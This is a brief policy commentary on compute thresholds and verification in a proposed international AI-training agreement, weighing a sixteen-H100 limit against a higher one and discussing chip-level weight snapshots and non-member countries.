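The threshold of sixteen H100s is very low. That many chips fit in two servers drawing about 20 kilowatts, and have roughly one forty-seventh of the computing power at which the export rule applies. University laboratories and small firms would exceed the threshold, and their landlords and equipment lenders would have to accept monitored premises. MIRI wants a low threshold because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so a high one would become unsafe. But a 20-kilowatt load is easy to hide, and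 millions of chips are already in use. A threshold in the thousands of chips would be far easier to verify and would burden far fewer people, though it would give up some of the protection MIRI wants.

A count also shows only what a cluster *could* do. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes having chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could check a sample of chips against the developer's records. That would help distinguish a prohibited training run from ordinary work, but it needs secure hardware and the cooperation of whoever holds the chips.

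Countries that refuse to join the agreement are the hardest problem, because an offshore subsidiary in one of them would fall outside it. Only governments could fix this. The countries that make advanced chips could refuse to supply non-members, but that would not affect chips already there.
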